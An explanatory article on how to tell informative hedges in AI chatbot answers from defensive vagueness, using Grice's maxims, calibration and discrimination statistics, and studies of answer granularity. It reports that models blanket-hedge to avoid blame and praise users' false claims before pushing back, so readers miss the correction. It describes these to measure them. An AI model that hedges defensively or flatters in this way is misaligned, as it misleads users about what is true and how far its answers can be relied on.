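# Telling informative uncertainty apart from defensive vagueness in AI answers

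## What a hedge tells the reader

A hedge is any wording that weakens or limits a claim, from "probably" to a condition or a warning. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, and they hedge only some of their answers. Some hedges help the reader by showing how far to rely on the answer or what could make it wrong. Others only guard against blame. The two kinds can look much alike, which makes AI answers harder for users, editors and testers to judge.

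### Three answers about a train

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last Sunday train leaves. Answer A is "22:40". Answer B is "22:40, but schedules may vary, so please check official sources". Answer C is "22:40 under the timetable valid until 14 December, but I have not seen the next one".

All three contain the same time. A has no hedge, while B and C each have one, in different forms. Researchers often define hedging by its vocabulary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, describes it as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". A search for such words would find the "may" in B but miss the hedge in C, which states the time firmly and limits it with a condition. The definition above therefore also includes conditions and warnings.

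C's hedge is an informative hedge, one from which the reader learns something about how far, or why, to doubt this particular claim. Someone travelling on the first Sunday of December can rely on 22:40, while someone travelling on the Sunday before Christmas knows that the time may be out of date and which document to look for. Anyone with a copy of the current timetable can also prove C wrong if the timetable shows 21:55 or expired in November.

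B's hedge can't be proved wrong, because schedules may always vary, and the traveller knew that before asking. Yet if the train turns out to have left at 21:55, anyone defending the answer can point to its sentence about official sources. This is defensive vagueness: hedging or imprecision that makes an answer harder to fault without telling the reader anything about its reliability. The word "defensive" describes the effect of the wording and doesn't assume that the machine has a motive. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that human speakers who commit strongly face more scrutiny if they are wrong, while hedging helps them avoid social consequences and keep their credibility. The paper adds that people may intuitively read similar motives into language models, which can lead to misunderstandings.

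B's sentence can still be informative, but that depends on the chatbot's other answers, which this traveller has never seen. If the chatbot gives only the times for most routes and adds the warning just where engineering works are under way, a regular user learns something from seeing it. If the chatbot adds the warning to every timetable answer, whether or not the model has reason to doubt it, the warning is a blanket hedge.

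Leaving out a hedge doesn't in itself make an answer worse. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. A hedge therefore makes a right answer worse, as the document shows with a pair of examples about MD5 hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The code for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well have memorised it. OpenAI accepts the right code on its own but counts it as a minor fault to introduce it with "If I remember correctly". For "gremlin", whose code a model is unlikely to have memorised, the approved answer admits to being unsure and recommends a tool that will calculate it.

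### Grice's account of conversation

"Schedules may vary" is literally a statement about schedules in general. Readers have to infer anything more, whether about a particular train or about the model giving the answer. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of such inferences.

Grice started from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort with some common purpose. People therefore expect one another to observe what he named the Cooperative Principle: contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. More specific maxims fall under it, in four categories:

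- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more than it requires.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or anything for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice compared the two halves of Quantity to help with a car repair. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following the maxims can also infer things the speaker didn't say, which Grice called implicatures. A driver who has run out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner may conclude that it is open, or at least that the speaker thinks it may be, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant.

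The maxim of Quality requires speakers to have adequate evidence for what they say, so a bare "22:40" implies that the speaker has it. A speaker who doesn't should say less or indicate that the evidence falls short. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which applies Grice's maxims to language models, combines Quantity and Quality into one requirement: an assertion should be as confident and elaborate as the speaker's evidence warrants. Its model sentence about sleep loss limits the claim in three ways: the effect "may" occur, "some studies suggest" it, and it concerns only declarative memory (memory for facts and events). The contrasting sentence begins "Without question" and extends the damage to every domain of cognition.

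The paper addresses overstatement, but a hedge can also understate the evidence. If dozens of careful trials agreed about sleep and memory, "some studies suggest" would be too weak. To judge whether a hedge is in proportion, a reader has to compare its wording with the evidence behind it.

The second half of Quantity, against saying too much, applies to answers like B. Grice saw that surplus information can raise side issues and mislead hearers into thinking it has some particular point, though he had doubts about including this half, since the surplus might merely waste time. A traveller who assumes the chatbot had a reason to mention changes may conclude that this service is unreliable, and give up an evening in town for fear of missing a train that leaves at 22:40 every week. Reassurance can backfire in the same way. In another of Grice's cases, someone asks whether something is true,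 and the speaker adds unasked that it is certain and gives the evidence, which may leave the hearer wondering whether the matter is in dispute.

Some maxims are also more urgent than others. Grice remarked that people criticize a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who asserts what they believe to be false. A needless caveat is a small offence by this measure, so speakers who worry about committing the larger offence are tempted to add one.

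### Somewhere in the South of France

The most important example for hedges involves two people planning a holiday in France. Both know that one of them would like to visit a friend if the detour is not too long. That person asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France."

This coarse answer is less specific than the planner wanted and more likely to be true. It is too vague to plan a route with, and the companion knows that, so it falls short of the first half of Quantity. Nothing suggests that the companion is refusing to cooperate. The only explanation Grice finds is that naming a town would have meant saying something without adequate evidence, which would violate Quality. So the reply implies that the companion does not know which town it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the general conflict, in which a speaker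 must choose between saying less than the hearer wants and saying more than the evidence supports. A speaker who chooses to say less also tells the hearer how much the evidence supports.

The inference assumes that a companion who knew the town would have named it. Grice said that speakers can opt out of cooperating, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed, and that opting out cancels the implicature. Later linguists added that if the planner already knows that the companion has the address, the same reply implies that the companion does not want to say, or does not want to go. A vague reply is therefore evidence of ignorance only for a hearer who has some idea of how the speaker talks when they do know.

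### When a speaker hedges everything

Another companion might answer every question about an address with a region, even when they know the town. The planner would still learn the region, but couldn't tell whether the companion knew the town.

Suppose half of a chatbot's timetable answers rest on shaky evidence. If it hedges nine in ten of the shaky answers and one in ten of the solid ones, then 90% of its hedged answers are shaky, and a reader who sees a hedge learns a good deal. If it hedges every answer, the reader learns nothing from a hedge, because 50% of the hedged answers are shaky, the same as for its answers overall. Actual models fall somewhere between these cases. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

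A blanket hedge causes two problems. New users assume cooperation, so they take the warning as a sign of real doubt and spend time checking answers that were sound. Experienced users learn to ignore it, and still ignore it when the train timetable really has changed. An open refusal to give train times would cause neither problem, because the assistant would plainly be opting out. The blanket hedge is closer to what Grice described as quietly violating a maxim, which is liable to mislead, because it suggests that the speaker lacks evidence no matter how much they have.

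In some communities, listeners who know the local customs may have little reason to take a vague answer as a sign of ignorance. The linguist Elinor Ochs Keenan argued in 1976 that Malagasy speakers in Madagascar tend to evade direct questions and give incomplete answers, because committing to a claim risks losing face and having information brings prestige. Defenders of Grice replied that his maxims apply only where speakers follow the Cooperative Principle, and that these speakers had chosen not to. That reply may well rescue the theory, but it does not help a reader who does not yet know whether a particular chatbot follows the principle.

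Grice's theory also may not fit machines. By his definition, a speaker who implies something must think the hearer can work it out, and it is unclear whether a language model thinks anything of the kind. The theory's account of the reader still applies, because people can draw the usual inferences from fluent, responsive text. Whether those inferences are true depends on whether the hedges really go with weaker evidence, and researchers can measure that without settling what, if anything, the model intends.

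Intention matters under some developers' rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as epistemic cowardice when their purpose is to avoid controversy or keep someone happy. A reader can seldom determine that purpose from a single answer. Grice allowed that several explanations may fit a remark, and that what it implies is then indeterminate. B's warning could come from a poor record of the timetable, a developer's wish to avoid complaints, or a habit learned in training.

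### Four tests

A hedge may report doubt truthfully and still be of no use to the reader. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing an action after receiving a signal instead of before. By this measure, even a true signal has no value if it would not change any choice.

Together with Grice's maxims and the statistics of right and wrong answers, this yields four tests for a hedge:

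1. Are hedged claims wrong more often than unhedged ones? This rests on discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones.
2. Does the hedge name the source of the doubt? This rests on the first half of Quantity, the duty to say enough for the purpose at hand.
3. Does the hedge change what the reader should do? This rests on the value of information.
4. Would the hedge be absent if the model were confident? This rests on the premise behind the South of France inference, that a speaker who knew more would have said more.

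These criteria are a proposal assembled from several lines of work, not an agreed standard. Parts of them resemble published guidance. OpenAI advises its models to mention a doubt if it would, or should, change what the user does, which is nearly the third test. The same passage lists causes of doubt, as the second test requires: gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions with no definite answer, and predictions. The hash examples are close to the fourth test, since the approved answer expresses doubt for "gremlin" but not for "hello", though OpenAI does not state this as a rule. All of this guidance is from the 2025 wording. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.

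In another of OpenAI's examples, which resembles the train answers, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer separates the motive that reports suggest from a further possible motive, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. The rejected answer says that it is hard to say and all just speculation. Both answers are hedged and may be honest, but only the approved one gives the user something to follow up.

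A reader needs only one answer to apply the tests about source and action. C gives an expiry date and refers the December traveller to the new timetable. B gives no specific reason for doubt, and its advice to check would apply to any train in the country. Establishing error rates takes many answers, and finding out whether a hedge would disappear requires asking again with better evidence. These slower checks are necessary because the form of C is easy to copy. If a model attached an invented expiry date to every timetable, its hedges would still have a definite source and a clear instruction, and the traveller at the station couldn't tell that the date was invented.

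## Marking each hedge and the claim it qualifies

Before anyone can test a hedge, they have to find it and work out which claim it weakens. A sentence often contains several claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a sentence introducing Amelia Earhart as an American aviator born on 24 July 1897. A model's confidence may be high for her nationality, her profession and even the year, and low only for the day.

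The procedure therefore starts by splitting the answer into claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own. The reader then marks every hedge and notes the claim it covers. Five working kinds are enough for most AI answers:

- Confidence word: "probably", "I think" or "about 70% sure". The claim stays the same, and the wording shows how strongly to believe it.
- Condition: "if you travel after 14 December". The claim holds only in certain cases.
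- Coarse answer: "in the 1840s" when the user asked for the year. The caution lies in the claim itself, so there may be no separate word to mark.
- General disclaimer: "please check official sources". It stands beside the answer and singles out no claim.
- Reply that commits to nothing: "it depends on many factors". It fills the place where a claim should be.

The kind of hedge affects how to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is informative. For instance, a tester can count how often claims with "probably" turn out wrong, but counting errors doesn't help with "it depends on many factors" because that statement never turns out wrong.

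### One answer, marked up

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot about the lighthouse in a seaside town: who designed it, when it opened, how tall it is, whether the public can go up and whether it is worth the trip. The chatbot replies:

> The lighthouse is probably the work of Thomas Reeve and dates from the 1840s. It is 31 metres tall. You can climb it on Saturdays if you come before November. Whether it is worth the trip depends on many factors. Some details may be out of date.

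| Claim | Hedge | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Reeve designed the lighthouse | "probably" | Confidence word |
| It dates from the 1840s | "the 1840s", and perhaps "probably" | Coarse answer, perhaps with a confidence word |
| It is 31 metres tall | None | None |
| Visitors can climb it on Saturdays | "if you come before November" | Condition |
| No claim about whether the trip is worthwhile | "depends on many factors" | Reply that commits to nothing |
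| No particular claim | "Some details may be out of date" | General disclaimer |

The word "probably" may qualify only the designer, or the date as well. The table has to record both readings because the grammar allows either. Two sentences would have removed the ambiguity: "The lighthouse dates from the 1840s. Its designer was probably Thomas Reeve."

The disclaimer has a similar fault. An old lighthouse's height and designer don't change, so the warning can only concern the opening hours, but the visitor has to work that out. "The Saturday opening may have changed since last summer" would attach the same caution to the one claim that needs it.

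A hedge's scope can be unclear even within a single claim. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) discusses the answer "probably March 10, 1879" to a question about Einstein's date of birth. The wording leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, so only the day is wrong, but a reader who needs just the year can't tell that it is safe to use.

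### Corrections that readers miss

The doubtful claim sometimes comes from the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven language models respond to requests that contain a factual error. The researchers took 2,685 false statements from exam questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba and put them into requests from a student looking for study material and from a professor looking for academic papers. For comparison, they also asked the models directly whether each statement was true.

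They then labelled individual phrases instead of giving each reply a single label. The explicit refutation label covers phrases saying that the statement "is false", and the indirect pushback label covers softer ones, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The other two labels, praise and confirmation, cover phrases that affirm the statement.

The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the student and the professor. Typically, fewer than half of the replies with pushback contained an explicit refutation. Of all replies to these two users, 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies to them. A professor who reads that a finding is "excellent and insightful", and later that the field has moved towards a more nuanced view, may well conclude that the hedge applies to some detail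 and that the finding still holds.

The researchers asked 300 crowdworkers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after replies with only indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation. For German speakers, the shares were 28.6% and 43.8%, so even explicit refutation failed more than half the time. One likely reason is that replies averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

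Chinese speakers reacted differently. The only replies that significantly corrected their beliefs were those that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. These participants also reported more education than the others, so the difference may not come from language. All the participants were paid to read carefully, unlike students revising for an exam.

The study also gives some idea of how reliable this kind of marking is. Pairs of native speakers agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80 in every language (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The annotators working in languages other than English started from one colleague's suggested labels, which probably raised the agreement. They did overrule some of the suggestions. For example, both German annotators refused to count certain adjectives, such as the German for "vivid", as praise.

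### The year, the decade or the century

A coarse answer is easy to overlook because it can read like a plain statement. It may be as much as the speaker can honestly say, as in Grice's example "somewhere in the South of France", or it may be a way to avoid being wrong.

Suppose the evidence gives a 65% chance that a lighthouse opened in 1843, a 95% chance that it opened in the 1840s, and a 99% chance that it opened in the nineteenth century. A wider answer is always at least as likely to be right as a narrower one it includes, so judging answers only by accuracy would favor very vague ones, such as "at some point in the last thousand years".

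Ellinger and Groh balance accuracy against informativeness, the amount an answer tells the reader. They start from a window of 1,000 years and measure how far the answer narrows it, on a logarithmic scale where an exact day scores 1:

informativeness = log(1,000 ÷ width of the answer in years) ÷ log(365,000)

Every tenfold narrowing adds about 0.18 to an answer's informativeness. A right answer scores its informativeness value, a wrong one scores −1, and no answer scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is therefore *p* × informativeness − (1 − *p*).

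| Answer | Chance of being right | Informativeness if right | Expected score | Expected score if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 65% | 0.539 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| The 1840s | 95% | 0.360 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| The nineteenth century | 99% | 0.180 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Giving the decade scores best. Naming the year scores no better than not answering, because the risk of error cancels the benefit of the extra detail. A grader who doesn't penalise errors would score the year slightly above the decade, and so reward the guess. If better evidence raises the chance that 1843 is right above about 84%, the year beats the decade even with the penalty, and "the 1840s" is needlessly imprecise.

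Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that the scale doesn't account for why the reader wants the date. "The nineteenth century" may be enough for a visitor who only wants to know whether the lighthouse is medieval, but it is useless to someone engraving a plaque.

Models often give specific answers when their knowledge supports only less specific ones. Ellinger and Groh took the birth and death dates given by Ministral 3 3B, a small model, and kept only the year. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates had the right year.

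They also trained four models to choose for themselves how specific their answers should be. They asked a model each question 20 times, took the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies shared, and trained the model to give it. Before training, Google's Gemma 4 31B said the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, when he actually died on 16 April. All 20 sampled replies agreed on April 1991, and the trained model correctly gave just the month and year.

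Replies can agree and still be wrong. All 20 replies gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, as did the trained model, but he was born in 1893. Training improved the balance of accuracy and informativeness on dates for all four models, although for Gemma, cutting every date to the year would have worked better.

### Loosening a claim until it meets a target

Dates have ready-made levels, and most other answers don't. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method that writes the looser versions itself. It works in five steps:

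1. Put the same question to a model 100 times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, such as "New York" and "NYC", and count each group.
3. Start with the largest group and add others, closest in meaning first, to form a series of growing sets. If most replies date Brexit to 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. For the largest US city, a set with New York and Los Angeles but not Chicago becomes "a coastal city".
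5. Take questions with known answers and measure how often the claims are true when the sets must cover, say, 20, 50 or 80 of the 100 replies. Choose a cut-off that meets the target rate of truth, and use it for new questions.

The closeness rule in the third step keeps the sets easy to describe, since it would be hard to find a natural phrase that covered 2016 and 2020 but left out 2019. The fifth step is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past cases to guarantee an error rate on new cases of the same sort. The guarantee applies to the rate over many questions, not to any single answer.

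Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the share of true answers rose as the claims became looser and stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. The small model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers 38.2% of these questions correctly. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the graders accepted less specific answers and GPT-4o wrote the looser claims. The method did much better on SimpleQA than the usual alternative of declining to answer when confidence is low. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, its accuracy rose more steadily than with that alternative.

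On both sets of questions, claims scored steadily lower on a measure of informativeness as their accuracy rose. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more cautiously gave less control, and the results soon became uninformative. A hand check of 53 of the looser claims found that they fitted 91% of the answers they should have covered, but about a fifth of the answers they fitted should have been excluded.

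When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model gave Kyiv as its top answer, which was wrong. The next version, a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The claim became true only when it was widened to a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine. A reader who sees only that final version learns something about the birthplace, but not that the model had guessed a city or why the answer doesn't name one. "A coastal city" is an even odder reply to a question about the country's largest city. "New York or Los Angeles" would show the doubt and give the reader two names to look up.

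For longer answers, Goren and colleagues apply the same idea claim by claim. The model gives each claim a confidence score and writes a series of less specific versions of the doubtful ones. The procedure keeps the most specific version that passes a threshold and drops the claim if none does. They compared this with deleting every doubtful claim, using a measure that combines the errors at different amounts of retained detail. In biographies by GPT-5.2, the measure was 36% lower when doubtful claims were made less specific than when they were deleted. The average reduction over five models was 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on a wider range of subjects.

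A very small change in wording can make a false claim true. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Goren and colleagues point out that the sentence would have been true if it had said only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

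### Is vagueness ever better than precision?

Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, calls an expression vague only if it has no sharp limits. "A long time ago" is vague in this sense, as are "tall" and "probably". "In the 1840s" is precise because it includes 1840 and excludes 1839. "Above six feet" is less informative than "six foot two", but it is also precise because it picks out a definite set of heights.

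Lipman, an economist, argues that vague words are surprisingly hard to justify between people who want the same thing. Suppose a speaker sees someone's height and describes it in one word to a hearer, who then acts on it, and the two succeed or fail together. A vague speaker calls some people of middling height "tall" on one occasion and "short" on another, which amounts to switching at random between several sharp rules. The pair's success rate is then the average of the rates those rules would achieve. Since an average can't exceed its highest member, at least one of the sharp rules does at least as well as the vague usage.

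In Lipman's example, the hearer must pick out Mr X at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. There are three people, with heights spread evenly over some range, and the speaker can say only "tall" or "short". The best rule is to say "tall" if Mr X is above the median height and "short" otherwise, and the hearer then tries the tallest or the shortest person accordingly. The hearer finds Mr X 58% of the time this way, compared with 33% by guessing at random. If the speaker instead became steadily more likely to say "tall" as height increased, with no dividing line, the hearer would find him 50% of the time.

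Lipman argues that the same argument applies when speakers are unsure of the facts, as they often are. They still hold some degree of belief, and a sharp rule for reporting beliefs beats a vague one. "About 70%" should therefore serve at least as well as "probably".

The entire abstract of Lipman's paper is "I don't know". Lipman suspects that the fault lies in the models rather than in people's vague speech, since real people may have no precise beliefs to report. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, compare this result with a newer account on which a hearer can learn strictly more from vague words than from precise ones, and argue that the two don't conflict. Lipman answers that the newer account depends on it being hard for speakers to state their probabilities directly. A chatbot can print a percentage as easily as an adverb, although the percentage may not be very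 informative.

In *What Game Theory can do for NLG*, van Deemter (2009) considers programs that turn data into text and finds that vagueness has a clear advantage when the interests of speaker and hearer differ. An artificial doctor that promises improvement "fairly soon" will get fewer complaints than one that promises it by midnight next Sunday. This vagueness is defensive because it protects the doctor without telling the patient when to start worrying if there is no improvement.

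When the speaker and listener have the same interests, several common arguments for vagueness actually support something else. A doctor who rounds 39.82 degrees to 40 spares the patient useless detail, but 40 is still a precise figure. Saying "a high fever" tells the patient that the reading is worrying, but the doctor could say that and give the number too. "The tall guy" works in a group of three because it means the tallest one, so the phrase as a whole isn't vague. Van Deemter accepts that vagueness may be unavoidable where there is no common scale, as with the beauty of a sunset.

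Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* gives a more positive answer, based on the fact that people draw the line for words like "tall" in different places. In its example, an Emperor is looking for a diamond thief among 1,000 suspects, and a dying witness has said that the thief is tall. If the Emperor takes "tall" to mean above average height, his men first search the 500 suspects who fit, in no particular order. If the witness used the word more loosely and the thief isn't among those 500, the men can expect to search 750 people in all, compared with 500 if the witness had said nothing.

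An Emperor who accepts borderline cases can find the thief faster. If 100 suspects are clearly tall, 400 are doubtful, and the thief is equally likely to be in either group, searching the clearly tall ones first takes about 175 searches on average, compared with 250 in random order. Confidence words can help in a similar way. Someone with an hour to check a long AI answer can start with the claims marked "possibly" and move on to those marked "probably", without knowing the exact probability that separates the two. This works only if the model's "possibly" claims are wrong more often than its "probably" claims.

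In *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, Green and van Deemter (2019) used experiments to try to separate the effect of vague expressions from that of other features that tend to come with them. They concluded that the benefits to readers came from the other features.

### Only as coarse as the evidence requires

This suggests a working rule that an answer should be no coarser than the evidence requires, and that the reader should be able to tell why it is that coarse. On the figures above, "1843" is too specific an answer for the lighthouse, while "the nineteenth century" omits the decade, which was 95% certain. Goren and colleagues' procedure follows the first half of the rule by keeping the most specific version that passes the threshold.

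The second half matters because readers can't see why an answer is coarse. "The 1840s" may reflect thin evidence, or a judgement that the visitor doesn't need the exact year. It may also result from training, since preference models can favour vague answers. For high-stakes uses, Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing where an answer has become less specific.

An answer can often explain its uncertainty in a few words. "The lighthouse dates from the 1840s; one guidebook says 1843 and another 1846" gives the decade, the reason it isn't more precise, and two dates to check. The marked-up answer gives only the decade, so a careful marker would note beside "the 1840s" that the reason is missing.

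## First test: are hedged claims wrong more often?

The most direct way to judge a chatbot's hedges is to count errors. A tester who knows the right answers sorts many claims into hedged and plain ones, then compares how often each kind is wrong.

### A thousand timetable answers

Suppose a rail company asks a chatbot 1,000 timetable questions and checks the answers against the timetable. The chatbot gets 50 wrong. It hedges 200 of its answers and states the other 800 plainly.

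| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 42 | 158 | 200 | 21% |
| Plain | 8 | 792 | 800 | 1% |
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A hedged answer from this chatbot is 21 times as likely to be wrong as a plain one, so the chatbot passes easily. Still, nearly four in five of its hedged answers are right, and a traveller who took every hedge to mean "this is wrong" would discard 158 correct answers. The difference was much smaller for the real answers in *Wrong with Confidence*, where the error rate for hedged answers was only 1.6 times as high as for plain ones.

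Error rates depend on both how hard the questions are and how the chatbot hedges. The likelihood ratio isolates the hedging by comparing how often the chatbot hedges when wrong with how often it hedges when right. It hedged 42 of its 50 wrong answers (84%) and 158 of its 950 right ones (16.6%).

likelihood ratio of a hedge = 0.84 ÷ 0.166 ≈ 5

To update the odds that an answer is wrong, a reader multiplies them by the ratio for its wording. Before the reader sees the wording, the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A hedge multiplies them by 5, giving 5 to 19, or the 21% probability shown in the table. A plain answer has a ratio of 0.16 ÷ 0.834, or about 0.19, which lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 99.

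On harder questions, a hedged answer would be more likely to be wrong, even if the chatbot hedged at the same rates. If half its answers were wrong and it still hedged 84% of the wrong ones and 16.6% of the right ones, 83% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 16% of its plain ones.

A chatbot that hedges every answer hedges all 50 wrong ones and all 950 right ones. Its ratio is 100% ÷ 100% = 1, so a hedge doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. Random hedging also gives a ratio of about 1, because 200 hedges spread randomly over the 1,000 answers would fall on about 10 wrong ones and 190 right ones, or 20% of each. A ratio below 1 would mean that the chatbot's hedged answers were wrong less often than its unhedged ones.

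Eight errors are not many. By the usual 95% margins, the true error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 27% for hedged answers and from 0.5% to 2% for plain ones. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the tester would expect about four hedged errors and one plain one, too few to compare.

A chatbot can also get a good ratio by hedging every answer on one topic. Suppose the 200 hedged answers are all of its answers about replacement buses. The overall ratio is still 5, but the hedges don't help someone asking about a bus tell a good bus time from a bad one. Among bus answers alone, the ratio is 1. A tester should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each type of question.

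### Calibration and discrimination

Some chatbots state their confidence as a number. The first test measures discrimination, but these numbers can also be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its 60% is a blanket hedge that doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so its discrimination is zero. A model that gave 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one would be badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could sort its answers without a mistake.

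The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The 60% model has one group and no gap, so its expected calibration error is 0.

They measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For the 60% model every pair is a tie, so it scores 0.5. When there are only two confidence levels, hedged and plain, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that are hedged and the share of right answers that are not. The timetable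 chatbot therefore scores (84% + 83.4%) ÷ 2, or about 0.84.

That is close to the best researchers get from real models on factual questions. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

At scores in this range, removing errors by refusing to answer also removes many right answers. The same paper simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence and a discrimination score of 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions also removed 52% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model would withhold 390 right answers to remove 200 wrong ones, and 50 of the 410 answers it still gave, or 12%, would be wrong. With a discrimination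 score of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss would fall below 5% only at a score of 0.95 or higher, which no method in the review achieved on questions of this kind.

Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should hedge its doubtful answers instead of withholding them. If the simulated model did so, users would keep the 390 right answers and know that hedged answers were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 12% for plain ones. The argument is reasonable, but this hedge only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.5, compared with 5 in the timetable example.

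### How well the wording separates right from wrong

Those scores describe signals that researchers extract from a model, for instance by comparing many replies to one question, but a reader sees only the wording of one reply. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reader can learn from that wording. They paid people to rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to predict such ratings. They then used the program to score models' answers to SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. Each model answered once with no special instruction and once after being told to hedge when unsure.

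| Model | Discrimination, no instruction | Discrimination, told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Without the instruction, readers could learn nothing from the wording of half these models about which answers were right. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the timetable chatbot, while GPT-5 barely changed. GPT-5 did have some usable information about its errors, because its score rose to 0.72 when the researchers asked for a numerical confidence instead. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell to 0.49 when it gave numbers. So a tester can't assume that a model with good confidence numbers also hedges well, or the reverse.

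These models are all more than a year old, so the figures are a better guide to the size of the differences than to any chatbot in use today. The scores also count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the separation comes from "I don't know" and not from hedges. Results vary with the questions too. GPT-5 mini, told to hedge when unsure, scored 0.81 on SimpleQA but only 0.60 on real Google searches. Anyone checking a chatbot should therefore test it with the questions and instructions it will get in practice.

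### When there is no answer key

Most people who ask a chatbot something don't have the answer, and a tester may not have it either. One substitute is to check the wording against the model's own consistency. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of faithful uncertainty, the match between the decisiveness of each claim and the model's intrinsic confidence in it. It takes four steps:

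1. Split the reply into claims.
2. Give each claim a decisiveness between 0 and 1, the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone.
3. Put the same question to the model another 20 times and count the replies that contradict the claim. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share that contradict it.
4. Take the gap between the two numbers for each claim, average the gaps and subtract the result from 1.

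faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The clearer wording of the lighthouse answer provides an example: "The lighthouse dates from the 1840s. Its designer was probably Thomas Reeve. It is 31 metres tall." Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70% and a plain statement to mean 100%, and the 20 new replies turn out as follows.

| Claim | Contradicting replies | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Gap |
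|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates from the 1840s | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Thomas Reeve designed it | 2 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
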